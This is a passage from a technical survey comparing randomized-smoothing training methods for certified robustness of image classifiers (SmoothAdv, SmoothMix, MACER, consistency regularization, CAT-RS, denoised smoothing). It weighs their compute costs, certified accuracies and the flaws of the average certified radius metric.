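| MACER | 16 | 14.1 | 3.1 | 9.4 |
| SmoothAdv | 22 | 23.1 | 5.0 | 3.0 |

Consistency regularization took almost exactly as long as its pass count predicts, but SmoothAdv took only 5 times as long as noise augmentation, when its count predicts 22 times. Part of the gap arises because attack passes take less compute than training passes. Measured in forward passes, the ratio is about 15. Jeong and Shin do not explain the remaining factor of three. Fixed overheads such as loading images cannot fully explain it, because adding a second noisy copy nearly doubled the time. They ran each baseline with its authors' own code, so some of the differences may reflect how well each program uses the GPU.

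The pass count therefore overstates SmoothAdv's training time, at least on this hardware. At 23.1 hours for 22 passes, 88 passes would take about 92 hours, or nearly four days, which agrees with the "few days" that Salman and colleagues report for a different card. That rate doesn't hold for the three-pass setting, because it gives 3.2 hours, less than Jeong and Shin measured for noise augmentation.

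Jeong and colleagues report the hardware for SmoothMix (one TITAN Xp card for CIFAR-10 and up to four for ImageNet) but no training times. Scaling from the SmoothAdv measurement gives an estimate of 13 or 14 hours to train a CIFAR-10 model, about three times as long as noise augmentation. On ImageNet, with three passes, SmoothMix should take about as long as the DDN variant of SmoothAdv. Both estimates could easily be checked by timing the released code.

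Published training times for MACER vary widely. Zhai and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10 for 440 epochs at 504 seconds each, a total of 61.6 hours, which is more than four times what Jeong and Shin measured. If Jeong and Shin trained MACER for 150 epochs, as they did their own CIFAR-10 models, the same speed would give 21 hours, and a difference in hardware or code could account for the remaining gap. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023), a paper on attacks against certified classifiers, remarks in passing that MACER makes training more than ten times as demanding. Counting passes gives a factor of 16 per epoch, or 47 for 440 epochs of MACER against 150 of noise augmentation. The factor therefore ranges from 3 to 47, depending on the schedule and on whether one measures time or counts passes.

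On ImageNet, Zhai and colleagues report that 120 epochs of MACER took 117.9 hours, 39% less than adversarial training. This implies that adversarial training took about 193 hours, or eight days. That is longer than the six days it took Salman and colleagues, but the hardware may have differed. Jeong and Shin's measurement on CIFAR-10 also supports Zhai and colleagues' claim that MACER trains faster than SmoothAdv, with the same 39% reduction. The claim would not hold against a SmoothAdv model with m = 1 and T = 2, which needs 3 passes per image, while MACER needs 16.

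### Fewer steps and fewer noise samples

The easiest way to reduce the number of passes is to lower T, the number of attack steps. For SmoothAdv on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, ε = 2.0 and m = 1, going from ten steps to two cuts the count from 11 passes to 3. This lowers clean accuracy by two points and certified accuracy by at most one point at the radii compared earlier. On MNIST, replacing SmoothMix's eight steps with one long step cuts the count from 40 passes to 12 and lowers ACR only slightly.

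Reducing m is a worse trade-off for SmoothAdv, because models trained with a large ε lose up to ten points of clean accuracy when m drops from 8 to 1. Two CIFAR-10 models with σ = 0.5, ε = 2.0 and nearly the same number of passes allow a comparison of the two kinds of saving. Salman and colleagues report the figures for the first model, and Jeong and Shin report those for the second.

| m | T | Passes | r = 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
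|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 24 | 57 | 46 | 38 | 28 | 22 |
| 2 | 10 | 22 | 53.1 | 44.9 | 37.2 | 29.1 | 24.0 |

Using the passes for noise samples gives four more points of clean accuracy, and using them for steps gives one or two more points at the largest radii. Noise samples seem the better use for most purposes, though each row comes from a single training run.

SmoothMix loses less from a small m, at least on handwritten digits, where its ACR stops rising at m = 4. Increasing m to 8 doubles the number of passes from 40 to 80 without raising ACR, and Jeong and colleagues recommend m = 2 or 4. Nobody has published the corresponding figures for SmoothMix on CIFAR-10, where it may need more noise samples.

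### Reusing work

SmoothMix takes its one-step adversary from an attack it already runs, which reduces the number of passes. With m = 2, a separate ten-step SmoothAdv attack would add 20 passes to SmoothMix's 12.

Zhai and colleagues list three ways of speeding up ordinary adversarial training that might also suit smoothed classifiers. Shafahi and others reuse each adversarial example for several iterations, Zhang and others restrict most of the attack's backpropagation to the network's first layer, and Qin and others replace part of the attack with a linear approximation of the loss around the image. Neither Salman and colleagues nor Jeong and colleagues use any of them. The linear approximation looks the most promising in principle, because averaging over noise makes the smoothed classifier's loss much smoother than the underlying network's, and the single-step results on MNIST are consistent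 with this. But an estimate from a few noisy copies is less smooth than the true average, so the idea needs testing at the small m used in training.

A larger reduction in computation is possible when several networks have to be trained. *Accelerating Certified Robustness Training via Knowledge Transfer* (2022) proposes transferring certified robustness from a teacher network that already has it to a new student network. In ordinary knowledge distillation, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's outputs. With one noisy copy per image and two networks of the same size, this would take one forward pass through the teacher and one training pass through the student. Counting a training pass as three forward passes, the total is four, against 184 for the largest SmoothAdv setting and 28 for SmoothMix.

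For a single network, training a teacher and then a student takes more computation than SmoothAdv alone. From the second network on, training only a student takes far less, which suits a developer who retrains often or changes architecture. Released models, such as those published by Salman and colleagues, can also serve as teachers. A student trained to imitate its teacher probably also learns the teacher's mistakes, so one would not expect it to certify much more than the teacher does.

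Pre-training spreads its computation in a similar way. Salman and colleagues trained each of their 16 pre-trained models on the roughly 1.2 million shrunken ImageNet images for 150 epochs, with T = 2 and m = 1. This took about 540 million passes per model, 24 times as many as the same settings need on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images. Fine-tuning then takes 30 epochs instead of the usual 150. Pre-training is a lot of computation to gain seven points at radius 0.25 on a single CIFAR-10 model, and it makes more sense when one pre-trained network serves several later tasks.

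### Certification costs the same after any training

CERTIFY runs the base classifier on about 100,000 noisy copies of each image, whichever method trained it. These are forward passes only, so they need no stored activations and can run in large batches. There are a great many of them, though. Certifying the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 takes about a billion forward passes, which can be compared with 150 epochs of training on the 50,000 training images:

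| Task on CIFAR-10 | Forward passes or equivalent, in millions |
|---|---|
| Training with noise augmentation | 22.5 |
| Training with SmoothMix | 210 |
| Training with SmoothAdv, m = 2 and T = 10 | 345 |
| Training with SmoothAdv, m = 8 and T = 10 | 1,380 |
| Certifying the test set once | 1,000 |

By this count, a SmoothAdv model takes more computation to train than to certify only when m = 8 and the attack has at least eight steps. Over the whole grid of 640 models, training takes about 270 billion forward passes and certification takes 640 billion. Most of the computation for tuning a training method by certified accuracy therefore goes to certification.

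Researchers reduce the compute needed for certification by certifying fewer images, such as the usual 500 on ImageNet. Jeong and Shin measured slightly different average certified radii for the released CIFAR-10 MACER models than Zhai and colleagues did. Jeong and Shin traced the difference to the original code, which by default certifies 500 consecutive test images instead of all 10,000.

A classifier is trained once, while the compute needed for certification grows with the number of inputs it receives in use. The largest SmoothAdv setting needs about 1.36 billion more forward passes than noise augmentation, as many as it takes to certify 13,600 images.

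## How do these methods compare with training that uses no attack, and with later approaches?

Jeong and Shin found that training with SmoothAdv took five times as long as training with noise augmentation, so a method that matched SmoothAdv's results without an attack would be attractive. The two best-known candidates are MACER and consistency regularization.

### Two methods without an attack

MACER, the method of Zhai and colleagues, maximizes an estimate of the certified radius. For each image it averages the network's sharpened probabilities over 16 noisy copies. It then puts the averages for the true class and for the strongest other class into the radius formula. The result is a soft radius R that gradient descent can increase. To the cross-entropy of the averaged probabilities, MACER adds the penalty

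$$\lambda\,\max\Big(0,\;\frac{\sigma\gamma}{2}-R\Big).$$

The penalty applies only to images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly, and a misclassified image contributes only its cross-entropy. The usual margin is γ = 8, so the penalty stops when R reaches 4σ, just above the largest radius that CERTIFY can return.

The consistency regularization of Jeong and Shin, which penalizes disagreement between noisy copies, adds λ times this term to the noise-augmentation loss:

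$$L_{\text{con}}=\mathbb{E}_\eta\Big[-\sum_c G(x)_c\,\log F(x+\eta)_c\Big].$$

Suppose a two-class network gives the true class 0.9 on one copy and 0.3 on the other. The average is 0.6 and the term is 0.92, of which 0.25 comes from the disagreement and 0.67 from the uncertainty (entropy) of the average. If both copies had given 0.6, only the 0.67 would remain. On MNIST at σ = 1.0, training with the full term gave an average certified radius (ACR) of 1.750, compared with 1.713 for the best version without the entropy part. Jeong and Shin found that penalizing disagreement alone often pushed predictions too close to uniform.

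### Scores on like terms

The next table gives ACRs on CIFAR-10 with the same ResNet-110 and 10,000 test images. The first five rows are from Jeong and colleagues, and the last three are from Jeong and Shin.

| Training | Attack? | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise augmentation | no | 0.424 | 0.525 | 0.542 |
| MACER | no | 0.531 | 0.691 | 0.744 |
| Consistency, default | no | 0.552 | 0.720 | 0.756 |
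| SmoothAdv, ε = 1.0 | yes | 0.544 | 0.684 | 0.660 |
| SmoothMix + one-step adversary | yes | 0.548 | 0.737 | 0.773 |
| Consistency, λ = 20 | no | 0.551 | 0.737 | 0.742 |
| SmoothAdv, best released model | yes | 0.544 | 0.717 | 0.785 |
| SmoothAdv + consistency | yes | 0.555 | 0.716 | 0.799 |

At default settings and σ = 0.5, consistency regularization beats SmoothAdv by 0.036. MACER beats SmoothAdv by 0.007, which is about the size of the sampling error. Tuning changes the order. With λ = 20, consistency regularization matches SmoothMix at σ = 0.5, but its clean accuracy is lower (59.0% versus 61.8%). At σ = 1.0, the best SmoothAdv model beats both.

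Adding the consistency term to SmoothAdv gives the highest ACR at σ = 1.0 but no gain at σ = 0.5. So at heavy noise, the attack seems to provide a benefit that agreement between noisy copies of an input does not. MACER's results are weaker on MNIST, where its ACR at σ = 1.0 is 1.598, compared with 1.620 for noise augmentation and 1.779 for SmoothAdv.

The order also changes on ImageNet. At σ = 1.0, SmoothAdv has an ACR of 1.040, and consistency regularization has 0.982 in Jeong and colleagues' paper but 1.008 in Jeong and Shin's. The later paper gives the disagreement and the entropy separate weights, which probably accounts for the difference. SmoothAdv also benefited from a search over 24 settings, whereas consistency regularization ran with a single λ. With 500 test images, the standard error of each ACR is about 0.07, more than the gap between the methods. The data support little beyond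 the conclusion that SmoothAdv is probably no worse than consistency regularization on ImageNet.

### What the average certified radius rewards

All these rankings depend on the ACR. An extra percentage point of votes for the true class raises the ACR more when the vote share is already near 100%. At σ = 0.5, raising the share from 50% to 60% adds 0.13 to an image's radius. Raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.38, which is over 30 times as much per percentage point.

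For this reason, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that the field should stop using the ACR. Of the 13 papers they reviewed on general-purpose smoothing from major conferences between 2020 and 2024, ten customized the model and claimed the best results so far. Seven of those ten based the claim on the ACR without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

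Their theoretical argument starts from a classifier that ignores the image and always returns the most common class. Its certified radius on images of that class grows without limit as CERTIFY takes more samples, and so does its ACR. They also compare it with a classifier that gives the right label on 90% of the noisy copies of every image, in a balanced two-class problem at σ = 1:

| Samples per image | Always the same label | 90% of votes on every image |
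|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking changes twice as the number of samples grows, and the classifier that is wrong on half the images stays ahead from 200 samples on.

The theorem is correct, but it requires implausible sample sizes on real benchmarks. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, a classifier that always predicts the same label would have an average certified radius of 0.38 with the usual 100,000 samples per image. It would need roughly 150 million samples per image to reach the 0.534 that Sun and colleagues measured for noise augmentation.

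Jeong and Shin's MNIST experiments include a more realistic example. At σ = 1.0, a consistency model with λ = 35 scored 1.654, above noise augmentation's 1.620. But its clean accuracy was 81.6%, compared with 96.4% for noise augmentation, so it misread about five times as many digits. At λ = 40, the network's accuracy fell to 11.3% at every radius, and it still scored 0.432.

One complaint about the ACR is that it favours confident images, because Φ⁻¹ is steep near 1. That steepness comes from the certificate, and the extra 0.38 is a real increase in the distance an attacker has to cover. The stronger complaint seems to be that averaging lets a longer radius on one image offset a wrong label on another, since most users would not accept that trade-off if they saw it.

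Sun and colleagues also claim that the bias has spread from the metric to the training methods. On CIFAR-10, the newer methods leave more images with a vote share near zero, and more with a share near one, than noise augmentation does. They also compared the average gradient that easy images (vote share above one half) and hard images (below one half) contribute to the weights at σ = 0.5. The ratio of easy to hard was 0.45 for noise augmentation, 0.78 for consistency regularization, 0.99 for SmoothMix and 1.00 for SmoothAdv. For SmoothAdv, this is weak evidence of a bias toward easy images, because their gradients were smaller than under noise augmentation (5.6 against 10.1). The ratio rose because the gradients of hard images fell even more.

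### Which conclusions survive without the ACR

Sun and colleagues recommend two replacements for the ACR. When the number of samples is fixed, they would report the best certified accuracy at each radius over all noise levels. When it varies, they would report the whole distribution of the vote share p_A, from which readers can compute certified accuracy for other sample sizes. For example, their own model at σ = 1.0 has a certified accuracy of 36.5% at radius 0.5 with 100,000 samples. With 100 samples and a 1% failure probability, an image needs a vote share of at least 0.81 to reach that radius, and 31.6% of the images have one. Neither replacement improves when a vote share rises but stays below one half, so both leave out progress on the hardest images, as the ACR does.

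Their experiments also include noise augmentation with four noisy copies per image, a baseline missing from earlier comparisons of SmoothAdv. The table shows certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5. The one-copy row is the baseline those comparisons used, and the third row is a variant without an attack, described below.

| Training | ACR | r = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
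| Noise augmentation, one copy | 0.525 | 65.7 | 54.9 | 42.8 | 32.5 | 22.0 | 8.3 |
| Noise augmentation, four copies | 0.562 | 68.7 | 57.6 | 45.7 | 34.0 | 23.7 | 9.4 |
| Four copies, reselected images | 0.672 | 68.5 | 60.1 | 51.0 | 41.8 | 32.4 | 16.7 |
| SmoothAdv, ε = 1.0 | 0.684 | 65.3 | 57.8 | 49.9 | 41.7 | 33.7 | 19.5 |
| SmoothMix + one-step adversary | 0.738 | 60.6 | 55.2 | 49.3 | 43.3 | 37.6 | 26.4 |

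Extra noisy copies of each training image account for about a quarter of SmoothAdv's gain in ACR at σ = 0.5. They account for about half at σ = 0.25, where four copies raise the ACR from 0.424 to 0.486 and SmoothAdv reaches 0.544. At σ = 1.0, they raise clean accuracy from 47.2% to 51.5% but lower certified accuracy at radii of 1.5 and above. SmoothAdv therefore keeps its advantage over this fairer baseline at large radii but loses most of it at small radii. At σ = 0.25 and radius 0.25, for example, it certifies 65.6% of the images, while noise augmentation with four copies certifies 66.7%.

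The four-copy baseline also weakens the claim that SmoothMix preserves clean accuracy. At σ = 0.25, it reaches 81.3%, while SmoothMix's 77.1% matched the one-copy baseline.

SmoothMix's lead over SmoothAdv disappears at σ = 1.0 in the comparison by Sun and colleagues, who used a stronger SmoothAdv model than Jeong and colleagues did. The ACRs are 0.788 and 0.790. The two methods differ by at most 1.3 points, and SmoothAdv is level or ahead at every listed radius except 2.0 and 2.5.

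### How far reselecting images can go

The third row of the table comes from an experiment in which Sun and colleagues tried to reproduce the progress in ACR by favouring easy images on purpose. They started from noise augmentation and made three changes:

- After 60 or 70 of the 150 epochs, they discarded every training image whose vote share for the true class was below a threshold of 0.4 or 0.5.
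- They showed the remaining images more often the larger their estimated radius was.
- They attacked the noise. PGD changes a noise vector until the base classifier mislabels the noisy copy, rescaling the vector to its original length after each step.

With all three changes, the model had the highest ACR on CIFAR-10 at every noise level, with values of 0.564, 0.760 and 0.844. At σ = 1.0, the cut left only 58% of the images for training. On ImageNet, a version without the reweighting achieved 85% to 97% of the ACR gain of the best earlier method.

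The third row contains only the first two changes, so it uses no attack. At σ = 0.5, it beats SmoothAdv on clean accuracy by three points, certifies more images at radii 0.25 and 0.5, ties at 0.75 and certifies fewer from 1.0 onward. The pattern is similar at the other noise levels. By interpolation between the listed radii, SmoothAdv overtakes the attack-free variant at a radius of 1.6σ for σ = 0.25, 1.5σ for σ = 0.5 and 1.3σ for σ = 1.0. A certified radius in that range requires the top label to win 90% to 95% of the votes. An attack seems to help mainly on images already past that point, where fresh random noise rarely produces a mistake to learn from.

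The experiment also gives mixed evidence on whether high ACRs come with lower accuracy on hard images. At σ = 0.25, discarding hard images left clean accuracy almost unchanged (81.2% against 81.3%) and raised certified accuracy at every nonzero radius, while attacking the noise lowered clean accuracy to 76.7%. At σ = 1.0, however, discarding hard images lowered clean accuracy by nearly five percentage points.

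### Confidence-aware training

Jeong, Kim and Shin (2023) had already built a training method around the difference between easy and hard images. Their confidence-aware training, CAT-RS, sets how demanding the loss is according to each image's vote share during training. For an image with a low vote share, the network trains only on the noisy copies that are easiest for it to classify. For an image whose noisy copies all get the same prediction, CAT-RS adds an adversarial loss that moves the noise vectors within a small neighbourhood to make the predictions worse.

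CAT-RS and the experiment of Sun and colleagues attack each noise vector separately, whereas SmoothAdv looks for one shift of the image to attack all m noisy copies at once. The two kinds of attack are the same when there is only one copy, as in the SmoothAdv models for ImageNet.

On CIFAR-10, all these methods have fairly similar certified accuracy when compared by their best result over the noise levels, as Sun and colleagues recommend. Each method has one model at each of σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, except in the row with 640 settings, which repeats the headline results of Salman and colleagues.

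| Training | r = 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise augmentation, four copies | 50.0 | 34.0 | 23.8 | 18.2 | 13.1 | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| MACER | 55.9 | 42.1 | 34.0 | 26.4 | 23.8 | 21.1 | 18.6 |
| Consistency | 57.5 | 46.0 | 35.9 | 29.1 | 22.9 | 19.6 | 16.6 |
| SmoothAdv, three models | 57.0 | 47.5 | 33.7 | 27.0 | 24.0 | 21.4 | 18.4 |
| SmoothAdv, best of 640 settings | 58 | 48 | 38 | 33 | 29 | 24 | 18 |
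| SmoothMix + one-step adversary or plain | 56.8 | 45.0 | 37.6 | 32.1 | 26.4 | 20.8 | 18.6 |
| CAT-RS | 58.8 | 48.2 | 38.5 | 32.7 | 27.1 | 22.0 | 19.3 |
| Sun and colleagues, all three changes | 59.3 | 48.3 | 38.9 | 34.1 | 29.0 | 23.1 | 20.6 |

CAT-RS beats the three-model versions of all the older methods at every radius in the table. Compared with SmoothAdv's 2019 results, which benefit from being selected from 640 settings, it is about a point ahead at some radii and up to two points behind at others. On ResNet-110 without extra data, later training methods have mostly made good results easier to reach and have hardly raised the best certified accuracies.

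On ImageNet at σ = 1.0, CAT-RS has an ACR of 1.071, compared with 1.047 for SmoothMix and 1.040 for SmoothAdv. It also matches noise augmentation's clean accuracy of 43.6% and exceeds its certified accuracy at every listed radius. This result is an exception to Sun and colleagues' claim that all current methods sacrifice hard images, although it is based on 500 test images.

### Denoisers in front of a pretrained classifier

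Larger gains came from replacing the base classifier. In 2020, Salman and others proposed denoised smoothing, which puts a denoiser D in front of an ordinary classifier f, so that the base classifier becomes f(D(x + η)). The certificate still holds, even if f was never trained on noisy images.

Carlini and others (2022) used an off-the-shelf diffusion model as the denoiser. Such a model learns to estimate the noise ε in a mixture

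$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon,$$

where the share of noise grows with the step t. To denoise a smoothed input, one picks the step at which √((1 − ᾱ_t)/ᾱ_t) equals σ, multiplies the noisy image by √ᾱ_t and subtracts the estimated noise. For σ = 0.5 in the model's own pixel units, this is the step with ᾱ_t = 0.8. Carlini and others remove all the noise in one pass, because the usual step-by-step procedure needs far more computation and accumulates errors that move the result away from the original image.

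"(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!" reported a certified accuracy of 71% on ImageNet at radius 0.5 using denoised smoothing, compared with 56% for the best SmoothAdv model. Little of this lead can come from a better training method, because the paper used pretrained models without training them further. Its classifier was a large vision transformer with about 300 million weights, pretrained on a much bigger image collection, while the SmoothAdv models are ResNet-50s with about 25 million weights, trained only on ImageNet. The denoiser is another large network. Separating the effects of data, size and method would require running SmoothAdv on the same transformer behind the same denoiser, and no prominent paper seems to have done so. Extra data also helped SmoothAdv on CIFAR-10 mainly at small radii, where denoised smoothing is strongest.

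### Adversarial training behind a denoiser

An attack has since returned to this setting. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, start from the denoiser's mistakes. If ε̃ is its estimate of the noise, the denoised image is

$$\hat x = x+\sigma\,(\varepsilon-\tilde\varepsilon).$$

Any error in the estimate therefore reaches the classifier, multiplied by σ. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distance between each clean image and its denoised version grew steadily with σ. A classifier trained on clean images thus receives inputs from a somewhat different distribution, a problem known as covariate shift.

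To address this, Hedayatnia and colleagues train the classifier on adversarial noise. For each training image, they draw a noise vector, take PGD-like steps that change it to raise the classifier's loss on the denoised image, and train the classifier on the result. They keep the denoiser fixed because retraining a diffusion model takes much more computation. Like CAT-RS, the method attacks single noise vectors and never estimates the smoothed average, so it is closer to SmoothAdv with m = 1 than to the soft objective. They report significant gains in certified accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and claim the best ℓ2 results so far on all three.

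### Choosing the noise level for each image

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) replaces the single noise level with one chosen for each image, using a second smoothed model to predict the best level. By default, its classifiers use diffusion-denoised smoothing rather than SmoothAdv or SmoothMix. Jeong and colleagues proved that varying the noise between neighbouring points ruins the certificate in high dimensions. The method avoids this problem because the second model certifies a radius within which its predicted noise level stays constant. The final certified radius is the smaller of the two models' radii.

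Each model gets half of the permitted failure probability, which lowers the largest possible radius with 100,000 samples only from 3.81σ to 3.79σ. To train the noise predictor, each training image is certified at several noise levels with just 100 samples, and the level with the largest radius is used as the label.

On CIFAR-10, the dual method certifies 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% more images than earlier methods with input-dependent noise at radii 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. These are relative gains, so a 20% gain would raise certified accuracy from 40% to 48%. On ImageNet, the gains are 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. Inference takes about 60% more computation than standard smoothing. The framework can also route images among existing smoothed classifiers trained for different noise levels, which could include SmoothAdv or SmoothMix models.
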